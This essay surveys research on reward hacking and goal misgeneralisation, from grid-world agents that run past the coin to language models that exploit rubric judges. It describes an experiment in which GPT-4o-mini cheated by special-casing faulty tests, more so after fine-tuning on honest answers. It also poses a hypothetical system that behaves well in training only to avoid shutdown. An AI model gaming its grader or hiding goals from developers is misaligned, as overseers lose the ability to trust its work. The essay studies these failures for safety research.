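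The repaired reward can rank a worse policy above a better one once the robot may choose rooms at random. In the same house as before, every room is worth 1 and the reward omits only the kitchen. A robot that cleans the attic on 60% of days and does nothing else has an expected reward and a true value of 0.6. If it instead cleans the attic on half the days and the kitchen every day, its expected reward falls to 0.5 but its true value rises to 1.5.

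Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or the two rank all policies identically. (Their abstract mentions only the constant case.) This is because a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Unless one of the two sums is constant or they always rise and fall together, some small shift in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. Such a shift is still possible if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal, or only those that are nearly free of randomness.

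With a finite set of policies, by contrast, there is always an unhackable pair of reward functions in which neither is constant and the two rank the policies differently. This makes guarantees possible, but they may cover very little. The 2025 paper *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that a repaired reward is unhackable relative to just two policies, the best one under the repaired reward and a reference policy.

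The theorem implies that patching cannot give a guarantee that holds for every policy the agent might find, unless the patches produce a perfect ranking, but it does not show that patching is useless. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises the definition as "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues accept that it is arguably too strict. A patch that reduces the worst outcome from a house fire to a dusty shelf matters a great deal to the owner, but the pair of rewards still counts as hackable. The definition also counts policies that are much better than their score suggests, even though an agent is unlikely to find them.

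It takes experiments to find out how often hackable rewards are actually hacked. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and others, who deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them led to hacking in five.

### How experts write rewards

Designers normally add and adjust terms until the agent's behaviour looks right. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with training in the field, mostly doctoral students, design rewards this way for an hour each.

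The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A simple correct answer was to give 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from this reward, but 97% of the participants added rewards or penalties for other things.

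When food and water were in adjacent corners, the best policy under 83% of the final reward functions was the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, this was true of only 47%. One participant gave a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. This worked when the corners were adjacent, but when they were opposite, the best policy was to stay hungry and keep drinking.

Most participants had ranked the states by how good each one was. Being hungry but not thirsty is better than being both, so it seemed to deserve a higher reward. But an agent's rewards add up over time, and staying at the water for a small positive reward can yield a higher total than making the long walk to the food. A reward term can match the designers' preferences for each state and still make the total favour the wrong behaviour. The same kind of mismatch led the arm to hold on to its brick.

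Trial and error also fitted the rewards to particular learning algorithms. Among the 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one standard algorithm. A designer who patches a reward until the agent behaves well may therefore find one that suits a single algorithm without stating the task correctly. The study used only one simple grid, so its percentages may not carry over to other tasks. However, real tasks usually require a designer to specify more than the four numbers in this study, which leaves more room for error.

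### Longer lists for language models

For language models, the clauses are often criteria in a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a common calculation in which a judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If the weights were 5, 3 and 2, for example, an answer that met only the two heaviest criteria would score 0.8. A developer who notices a bad habit can add a criterion against it without writing code.

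Such a reward can go wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two causes. In a medical experiment, the researchers trained a model with a strong judge to keep errors in applying the rubric low. A panel of leading models then compared its answers with those it gave before training. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges comparing overall quality without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training improved what the rubric measured but apparently made the answers worse overall.

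*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for clinical consultations. After a model was trained on summed rubric scores, two judges from different model families compared its answers with the untrained model's, without seeing a rubric. One judge preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and the other in nearly all. Errors by the judge contributed here too. On nearly half of the physician-written criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the trained model's answer and a judge from another family did not. Before training, this happened on about a quarter of the criteria.

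*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. The biases include favouring long answers and answers that agree with the user. Hacking occurs when training raises the bias part of the score. Adding criteria can bring the rubric closer to true quality, and precise criteria may leave less room for the judge's biases. But if the judge is too lenient, each extra criterion also gives the model another point it can gain by adding a plausible sentence.

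It remains uncertain whether a longer or finer rubric reduces hacking overall. Both medical experiments compare a trained model with its untrained version, not a short rubric with a long one. They show that a detailed rubric can be a poor guide once a model trains on it, even with a strong judge. The judges that saw no rubric are also language models with their own biases, so their verdicts are good evidence of a problem but not an exact measure of its size. Telling the model not to exploit its grader is a separate remedy, because it changes the model's instructions rather than how the judge scores it.

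### Treating the written reward as evidence

All these repairs assume that the agent will take the written reward literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the agent should instead treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. They reason that a designer picks a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, so the agent should trust the reward there and be unsure about it elsewhere.

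In their main example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward on maps with grass and dirt paths and forgets that there might be lava. The robot starts with a range of possible true rewards and asks how likely Alice would have been to write her reward if each of them were the true one:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces on the training maps)

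β represents how good the robot assumes Alice is at designing rewards. The training maps contain no lava, so the robot's behaviour on them would be equally good whatever she thinks of lava. The robot therefore cannot infer her view of lava from her reward.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely as the value of crossing a patch of lava, and that crossing saves 2 points of travel. Crossing would then score −8, 2 or 12, while going round would score 0. The average score for crossing is 2, so a robot that maximises its average score will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here means going round, because crossing could score −8.

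The method worked reliably in small grid worlds where the robot could directly detect each type of terrain. It also handled a case of reward hacking in which two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training but not afterwards, and the robot went to the target that both sensors identified. The method did less well when Alice's reward depended on the output of a classifier trained to recognise grass, dirt and targets. The robot considered only rewards that were weighted sums of its raw sensor readings, which a classifier's output is not. It therefore had both to find a weighted sum that fitted the behaviour and to work out how uncertain to be about it.

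A cautious robot also avoids good surprises. It would go round the unfamiliar patch even if the patch were a pot of gold, because its calculation would be the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the designer. They also point out that the method requires the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the possibilities the robot considers, and that their version uses computationally intensive planning and handles only rewards that are simple weighted sums.

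A more basic limit is the assumption that the designer's written reward produces nearly the best behaviour in the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps this assumption. The results of Booth and colleagues partly support it, since many experts wrote rewards that worked in easy layouts and failed in hard ones. But 17% of them failed even in the easy layouts, and the boat's score was wrong on the course where the agent trained. Under inverse reward design, such a score would count as evidence that the designers wanted the boat to circle.

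### Saying the same thing more than once

Gillen's *Detect Goodhart and shut down* instead uses extra clauses to detect when a system is exploiting its goal. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people or machines optimise for it. Gillen compares an exploited goal to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data but fails on new data. Researchers detect overfitting by testing the model on data kept out of training. He suggests describing a goal in more ways than necessary, giving the system only some of the descriptions to optimise, and using the rest as a check.

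For example, the goal might be that the user has hot coffee on the desk in five minutes. Gillen holds back other descriptions of the outcome, such as that there are no loud noises, the number of people in the house stays the same and the kettle in the kitchen boils the water. An ordinary plan would meet all of these anyway. A plan that fails one has probably exploited a gap in the goal, so the system should stop and let people rework the goal. The man with the Outcome Pump could have used "the building is still standing" as a check of this kind, to stop the device if a plan failed it. The clause is less useful as part of his wish, because the device will find another way to move his mother.

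The check loses its value if the designers keep adjusting the goal until a plan passes, because this fits the goal to the check. A system that knows about the check may also look for plans that pass it without being any safer. To address this, Gillen proposes giving the system a conditional goal of pursuing the coffee if the description of it is correct and shutting down otherwise. Such a system would have reason to keep the result accurate, as a patient does with a medical test, because what it should do next depends on the result. The system would have to treat the correctness of the description as something it can't influence, and Gillen acknowledges that specifying this could be very difficult.

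One commenter objected that clever solutions and exploits are the same kind of thing, and that people only call a solution an exploit when they dislike the result, so a check that blocks exploits will also block good ideas. Gillen replied that an exploit depends on a difference between the written goal and the real one, so a check made up only of things people want will not stop a good plan. The two largely agreed that the danger is in checks that describe what people expect rather than what they want. For example, the user probably doesn't care whether the water came from the kettle, and a check that requires the kettle rules out a good coffee machine.

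Another commenter doubted that the conditional goal would work, because a system that prefers some plan to shutting down may try to make that plan pass. Gillen answered that the value of an honest result removes this motive, but the commenter replied that honesty is useful to the system only if it already wants what people want. The objection is serious because the scheme is meant for cases where designers have failed to specify what people want.

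Gillen offers no experiment and says the scheme probably has fatal flaws. Holding back some criteria is still a sensible precaution, and the researchers who compare rubric scores with an independent judge's verdicts do something similar. The conditional goal is harder to use because it needs a planner with an explicit goal that someone can write in. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent only scores, and even error-free scores can leave it with the wrong goal.

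## Why a correct reward can still teach the wrong goal

Correct feedback can leave a system with the wrong goal if that goal would have earned the same feedback. Adding a clause to the reward doesn't help with this unless the clause changes some score that the system receives in training. The argument has four steps:

1. Training scores a system only on what it does in the situations it meets.
2. If two goals lead to the same scores in all those situations, the scores do not favour either goal.
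3. A clause about situations that never occur in training leaves every training score unchanged.
4. So the clause does not make the system more likely to learn the intended goal. The learner's inductive bias, together with chance, decides which goal it learns.

### A clause that never applies

In a hypothetical platform game, the coin is worth 10 points and always lies at the right-hand wall. One agent, the seeker, heads for the coin wherever it is. Another, the runner, heads for the right-hand wall. The designers want a seeker. To make this explicit, they add a reward clause that deducts 5 points for finishing a level without the coin.

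| Agent and reward | Coin at the wall (training) | Coin moved off the runner's path |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker, original reward | 10 | 10 |
| Runner, original reward | 10 | 0 |
| Seeker, with the clause | 10 | 10 |
| Runner, with the clause | 10 | −5 |

In training, no agent can reach the end of a level without reaching the coin, so the clause never applies. The reward enters the update rule only as a multiplier, and the clause changes none of the multipliers. Two training runs, one with the clause and one without, would therefore produce identical networks if they began with the same random weights and made the same random choices. Once the coin moves, the clause increases the penalty for the runner's failure but does not make that failure less likely.

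A clause that does apply in training can be just as ineffective. Suppose the designers deduct the 5 points whenever a level ends without the coin, including when the agent dies on the way. If the seeker and the runner each die in a fifth of the training levels, each agent's average score falls from 8 to 7. The clause may make both agents more careful, but it doesn't favour one over the other, because it lowers their scores equally.

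The clause has other uses. If the designers test the agent with the coin moved, they are less likely to overlook a score of −5 than a score of 0. If they also train on levels with the coin moved, the seeker's advantage on those levels is 15 points instead of 10. An agent that keeps learning after deployment would also lose points for running past coins, although by then it would already have failed.

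Two approaches get around this argument without changing the training situations. One is to let the learner read the clause, which an ordinary reward function does not allow. The other is to score something besides behaviour. Shah and colleagues note that their account assumes a score based only on a model's outputs. Researchers who could read a network's internal computations might select models that behave well for the right reasons, though they might also end up with a model that misleads their tools.

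### The same argument in formal terms

The coin game has a property that Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call goal-environment ambiguity. Let S be the set of conditions that training covers, U the training reward, and Ũ some other reward. Training is ambiguous between the two if they have the same best policies in every training condition:

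best policies for U in σ = best policies for Ũ in σ, for every σ in S

The other reward, Ũ, "substantially diverges" from U if, in some condition, every policy that is best for Ũ does very poorly on U. Suppose training is ambiguous between U and such a Ũ, and the training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that the method may then produce an agent that competently pursues Ũ in new conditions.

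Suppose we add a clause to a reward U, and let C be the number of points the clause adds or deducts. If C is zero for everything an agent can do in the training conditions, then U + C has the same best policies there as U, so training is as ambiguous as it was before.

One of their examples concerns a model that learns to say whether a piece of code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If every label is right, a model that reports whether the code is correct will give the same answers in training as a model that predicts what the engineer would say. The two models will differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The developers could write in their guidelines that only true correctness counts, but this would not change any of the labels, so the labels still would not distinguish the two models.

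Friedl and colleagues also consider errors in the labels. If the engineer makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, then every model that is optimal in training predicts the engineer's labels instead of reporting its own best guess. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a model may still learn to predict the engineer's labels, but it need not. Correcting the specification therefore helps, but it does not guarantee that the model will report its own best guess.

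The probability of the remaining failure depends on the assumption that the training method is equally likely to produce any agent that is optimal in training, which no real method is. The proof shows that scores alone cannot guarantee the intended goal when training is ambiguous, but it does not establish how often real learners learn the wrong goal.

### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues ran the coin experiment in CoinRun, one of the arcade-style Procgen games, which generate a new level for each attempt. The agent sees the screen as an image, starts on the left, and has to get past enemies and obstacles. In their version, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. The agent got a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no reward for anything else.

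The trained agents reached the end of the level competently. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end. They missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so it may have had some influence on them. The training levels varied enough to teach the agents to handle new obstacles, but the coin's position did not vary, so training did not separate the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end.

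The researchers did the same with a maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese. They trained the agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the agent went to the corner anyway.

In these two games, the agent followed a position instead of an object. Langosco and colleagues also tested an agent for which position was not a useful cue, training it to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. They then put it in a maze with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. This was the wrong choice if the designers wanted it to seek lines, but training had never made it choose between colour and shape. A clause awarding points for red lines and none for yellow gems would have stated that intent perfectly,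 but it would not have changed what the agent learned, because neither object appeared in training.

Another experiment used a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen. The reward function was already explicit that keys had no value of their own, in that it always gave zero for them.

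### When training does contain the answer

The argument so far depends on two goals fitting the feedback equally well. Agents can also learn the wrong goal when the feedback contains enough information to rule it out, as Shah and colleagues found with a small game called Monster Gridworld.

The agent moves around a grid collecting apples, which are worth 1 point each. Monsters chase it, and it loses 1 point if one hits it. It can also pick up shields, which are worth no points, but if a monster hits the agent while it has a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

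The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. In the first 25 steps, monsters are almost always present, so an agent that always prefers shields does about as well as one that prefers them only when they are useful. Later in the long episodes, the agent had often destroyed every monster, but it kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes.

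In training, this agent had received points for eating apples but never for shields. A person who studied its record could have worked out that shields mattered only as protection. But training adjusts the policy to score well, not to pursue the goal that best explains the rewards, and a policy that overvalued shields scored well.

The pressure against such a policy can be weak, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the monsters are all gone by step 20 in one training episode out of 50, and an agent that then switches to apples collects one more apple than an agent that does not. Switching adds an average of 0.02 points per episode. If scores vary by several points between episodes for other reasons, a learner may need very many episodes before this difference has much effect. The real agent ended up somewhere between the two goals, with a weaker preference for shields than the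 most extreme version of the wrong goal would produce.

A clause deducting points for picking up a shield after the last monster has gone would apply only in those rare final steps. It would increase the difference in reward there, and a large enough deduction might change what the agent learns. An explicit clause is therefore more likely to help in Monster Gridworld than in the coin game, where even a million-point deduction would have no effect on what the agent learns.

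Shah and colleagues describe another game, in which the agent changes its own situation by getting better at its task. It earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. At first the agent is so clumsy that chopping faster always earns more reward. It would therefore improve in the same way whether its goal was to chop as fast as possible or to chop sustainably, until it became good enough to cut down every tree. In most copies of the environment it cut them all down, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to hold back. When the researchers stopped trees from growing back once all were gone, the agent cut down every tree and could never recover. Adding a penalty for felling the last tree would have had little effect on training before the agent was able to fell it.

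### What decides between tied goals

If the scores do not determine which goal a system learns, designers need to know which goals their learning method favours. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy may be easier because it depends on simpler features. For example, moving right appears to be easier to learn than moving to a coin. A proxy may also be denser, meaning that the agent can achieve it more often or sooner. An agent can collect a key at once, for example, but it can open a chest only if it already has a key.

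They compare this with evolution, which selects for reproduction but has produced humans who mostly care about things like food and love. Langosco and colleagues also cite earlier work by Singh and others, who observed that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy. Learning a proxy may therefore be how a limited learner does well at a hard task, so it isn't always a defect that more careful training would remove.

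Different parts of one system can also learn different proxies. The CoinRun agents had a critic, which estimates future reward from the current situation, and an actor, which chooses the moves and learns using those estimates. In 950 game images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actor kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 trials in which it got that far. The critic had learned something like "get to the wall" and the actor something like "move right". As Langosco and colleagues point out, an actor could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the correct values.

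The preference for colour in the gem experiment does not seem to be a general rule. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses attracted the agents most and the colour black attracted them least. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the type of network they used, which earlier studies had found to favour shape. But Langosco and colleagues also trained neural networks on images of mazes, and their agents followed colour. A designer who used either result to predict how a new agent would generalise could easily be wrong.

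Brown and Young mainly study how earlier training affects later goals. They trained 12 agents to pursue a single object and another 96 to pursue one object and then a second. They then offered every agent each of 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, but they largely did. The researchers used each agent's choices in some of the pairs to score the objects, and these scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

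The agent often kept goals from the first stage of training through the second, even for features that the second object did not have. Established preferences also interfered with new ones. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued the second object's other feature much less than when they shared none.

To explain this, Brown and Young propose a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that all values start at zero and that training on an object raises its colour and shape values equally until they total 6. An agent trained on a red cross ends up with 3 for red and 3 for crosses. If its next goal is a black cross, the shape is already worth 3, so training adds only 1.5 to crosses and 1.5 to black.

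| Order of training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then black cross | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

Both agents received correct rewards for the same two objects. Each is then offered a red ring and a black ring, and rings have no value in themselves. In the model, the odds of choosing one object over another are e raised to the difference in their values. The difference here is 1.5, so when the agent that started with the red cross picks a ring, it picks the red one about 82% of the time, even though its most recent training rewarded only black crosses. The other agent picks the black ring just as often.

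Training order mattered less in the experiments than this example suggests. A version of the model that ignored it predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full one, and Brown and Young conclude that order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation. They also trained each agent only once, with a single network design and learning algorithm. Still, the full model, when fitted only to agents trained in one stage, successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. If similar models worked for larger systems, developers could find out before training which of several equally rewarded goals a system was likely to learn, but so far the evidence comes only from mazes.

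### Language models with correct answers

Language models can face the same kind of tie. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment in which option A was the correct answer to every multiple-choice question in the biased training set. The labels were right, but always choosing A earned the same reward as choosing the correct answer. The model learned to choose by position, and its written reasoning could support the correct answer even when it selected A instead.

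*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) reports that training a model only on honest answers made it cheat more. The experiment was partly a test of Alex Turner's (TurnTrout's) earlier argument that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems along with some test cases, one of which was wrong. One problem was to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A model can pass such a test only by cheating, which here means writing code that treats that input as a special case. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and it cheated 28% of the time.

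They then sampled ten answers to each problem, kept only honest ones, and checked the results with a judge model and by hand. This left 146 examples. They removed the instruction that had encouraged cheating and fine-tuned the model on these examples.

On new problems of the same type, the fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original. When the researchers kept the instruction during fine-tuning, cheating fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers. Training on honest examples without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as training on dishonest examples with it.

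The likely explanation is the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. According to *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, the model mentioned the test cases in its reasoning in half of the honest examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In the example with three numbers, it considered adding a special case for the faulty test before it wrote the correct function. Fine-tuning on such text makes the model more likely to think about the tests without being asked, which sometimes leads it to cheat.

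Another possibility is that the examples contained a hidden trace of the original instruction that only the same model could pick up. To check this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. But every model cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it, so a trace specific to GPT-4o-mini can't be the whole explanation.

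It is debatable whether this counts as goal misgeneralisation. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* says that its training data did not leave the intended behaviour open, as training data does in the standard cases, because the training and test problems were of the same kind. One commenter replied that discarding the dishonest answers had itself created a difference between training and test. More importantly, only the final answers were perfect. The model also learned to reproduce the reasoning, some of which was about getting round the tests. Commenters suggested training on the answers alone to show how much of the effect depends on the reasoning.

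Reinforcement learning that scores only final answers has a similar weakness, because a single score scales the update for the whole output, including the reasoning. A stricter rule against special cases would not have helped here, because every example already complied with it. The researchers do not think their procedure explains why leading models cheat today. They confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

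### How common is the failure?

Researchers designed most of these examples to go wrong, so they are poor evidence of how often goal misgeneralisation occurs. In the original maze game, for instance, the cheese lies in a random place, but Langosco and colleagues moved it to the corner for training. The example of the agent that followed the wrong partner among the spheres wasn't designed to go wrong, but a single case doesn't establish a rate. The coin remains the standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain the problem.

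Measuring the rate would also require a rule about what to count. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition used by Langosco and colleagues requires low reward in the new situation but does not specify how low. The agent in Monster Gridworld still collected apples, but fewer, so whether it counts depends on the threshold chosen.

Shah and colleagues suggest testing more systematically, by varying features that stayed the same throughout training and measuring what fraction lead to the wrong goal. Real systems have many such features. For example, an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic might have learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange whatever kind of meeting she prefers. Brown and Young's test is partly systematic, because they report on all their agents and not just the ones that failed, but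 they designed their mazes to leave the choice between features open.

The objection is right about frequency, since the coin game does not show that most trained systems pursue the wrong goal. But it gives no reason to add the extra clause. If a learner's inductive bias usually favours the intended goal, the designers did not need the clause, and if it favours the proxy, a clause that changes no training score will not help.

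### Does pretraining favour the intended goal?

The game-playing agents started from random weights and had to learn what a coin was from the same rewards that were supposed to teach them to pursue it. A language model has already learned what people mean and want from a vast amount of text. For such a model, an intended goal like "be helpful" may therefore be easier to learn than an odd proxy that happens to fit the training data. Shah and colleagues include pretraining, the initial stage of learning from broad data, among the methods that often make systems more robust. If goals in language models persist as they did in Brown and Young's mazes, good dispositions from pretraining might also survive ambiguous later training.

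Some evidence suggests that similar training can spread a bad habit widely in one pretrained model and hardly at all in another. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a set of about 750 coding problems that models can exploit in 26 ways. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, after fine-tuning on some of the exploits, models in OpenAI's GPT-OSS family used others much more readily than models in the Qwen 3 family did. The Qwen models improved significantly at the unfamiliar exploits only when the researchers explicitly asked them to cheat.

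This is evidence that pretraining affects which goal a model learns, but not that it reliably favours the intended one. The multiple-choice model was also pretrained, yet it learned to choose by position, even when its own reasoning supported the right answer. A pretrained model has learned about answer keys, graders and tests as well as honesty and helpfulness, so pretraining can make the proxies easier to learn too.

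A system can also know what people want without pursuing it. In Shah and colleagues' example, the scheduling assistant may know that Alice now prefers video calls and still try to talk her into going to a restaurant. In a more worrying hypothetical, they describe two systems that behave identically throughout training. One does its task as intended. The other has a different goal but behaves well because it understands that its developers will shut it down if it misbehaves. A simple game-playing agent could not follow such a strategy, but a system that knew enough about its developers might. Adding a penalty for misbehaviour to the reward would not distinguish the two systems, because neither would misbehave during training.

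## Adding training situations that separate the goals

Designers can also leave the reward unchanged and show their intent by example, by placing the coin somewhere other than the end in some levels. This requires no new clause in the reward, but a person or procedure has to find the situations that separate the intended goal from the proxy.

### How much variety is enough?

The amount of such training data needed differs a lot between tasks. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. Agents trained with random placement in only 2% of levels ran past the coin far less often than agents trained with the coin always at the wall. Increasing the share made this mistake even rarer.

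In another version of the experiment, Shah and colleagues put the coin at a random position in the last 20% of every training level. This was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one.

Agents in the maze game needed more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and trained agents with regions of different sizes. Agents trained with larger regions did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but the improvement was gradual, and agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because location was by then an imperfect guide. It was still useful, though, because a mouse that heads for the corner of a small region ends up close to the cheese.

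In Monster Gridworld, an agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Training on longer episodes fixed this, and an agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes. The designers didn't have to know what the proxy was, because the longer episodes included times when the monsters were gone.

### Why rare situations may not be enough

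*Why a correct reward can still teach the wrong goal* dealt mainly with training that contains no distinguishing situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training that contains a few. It calls each possible version of a task a level. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than an amount C below the best possible score on the intended goal. A level does not distinguish the goals if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal.

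Two further quantities are α, the share of distinguishing levels in training, and ε, the largest shortfall in average score that a training method might leave uncorrected, on a scale from 0 to 1. We include ε because training never finds exactly the best policy.

Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which optimises the average score over a fixed mix of levels. If α is no larger than ε, this training might produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment. If a share β of deployment levels is distinguishing, that policy's true score in deployment is more than β × C below the best possible.

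Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and that training may leave it up to 0.02 short of the best possible score. A policy that always finds the cheese scores 1, while one that always goes to the corner gets the cheese only when the cheese is there.

| Training mazes with the cheese elsewhere (α) | Corner-seeking mouse's average | Could training leave it uncorrected? |
|---|---|---|
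| 0% | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1% | 0.99 | Yes |
| 2% | 0.98 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.90 | No |

In training with α at 1%, the corner-seeking mouse was almost indistinguishable from a perfect one. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of mazes after deployment, the corner-seeking mouse averages 0.10.

The proof follows the same reasoning. The proxy policy loses nothing on levels that do not distinguish the goals and at most 1 on levels that do, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. Like the proof by Friedl and colleagues, the theorem shows only that misgeneralisation is possible, because it does not model inductive bias.

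Once some training levels separate the two goals, an extra clause in the reward can make a difference. Suppose the coin is off the direct path to the wall in 1% of the coin game's levels. An agent that seeks the coin then beats one that runs to the wall by 10 points in each of those levels, or 0.10 points per level on average. Deducting 5 points for finishing without the coin raises the average gap to 0.15. If training leaves average shortfalls of up to 0.12 points uncorrected, the deduction is enough to rule out the agent that runs to the wall. But raising the coin's value from 10 points to 15 would have the same effect, so the benefit comes from the size of the difference in reward. That benefit may disappear if the training method rescales rewards.

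### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Designers could add more distinguishing levels if they knew which levels those were. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose finding them through regret, which is the reward an agent misses out on in a level:

regret = best achievable average reward in the level − the agent's average reward there

The corner-seeking mouse has zero regret when the cheese is in the corner and a regret of 1 when the cheese is elsewhere and within reach. With α at 1%, its average regret over training is only 0.01. But an adversary that picks levels to maximise regret would show it only mazes of the second kind, raising its average regret to 1. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when the adversary chooses the levels.

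By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the best possible result on this measure is also within ε of the best true score in deployment, for any mix of levels available to the adversary. If ε is 0.02, the mouse must average at least 0.98 out of a possible 1, even if deployment never puts the cheese in the corner.

The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, so one policy can be best in every level and have no regret under any mix of levels. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε under the adversary's mix, and so under every other mix, including the one in deployment. The proof holds even if the designers don't know the proxy goal.

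The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot see everything that matters about its level. If two levels look the same but call for different actions, no policy can avoid regret in both. The adversary may settle on such levels, and the agent then has no incentive to improve on levels where its regret is already lower. The guarantee also weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of the maximum regret.

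Training on the levels where the agent scores lowest can fill the training set with impossible levels. If walls surround the cheese, every policy scores 0, so the maze has the lowest score but zero regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents this way on their first maze task, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the adversary's collection for most training mixes, and the agents did not learn to handle even ordinary mazes.

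### Regret in three small mazes

The theorems assume idealised training, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested real training methods in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The second also has a dish, which usually holds the cheese. The third is a version of the keys-and-chests task. Most of its training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing ones have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

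To avoid the failure, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to distinguish the goals in the first and third tasks, and about 1% in the second. The theory gives no reason to expect a single threshold for every task, so these figures are consistent with the 2% that was enough in CoinRun.

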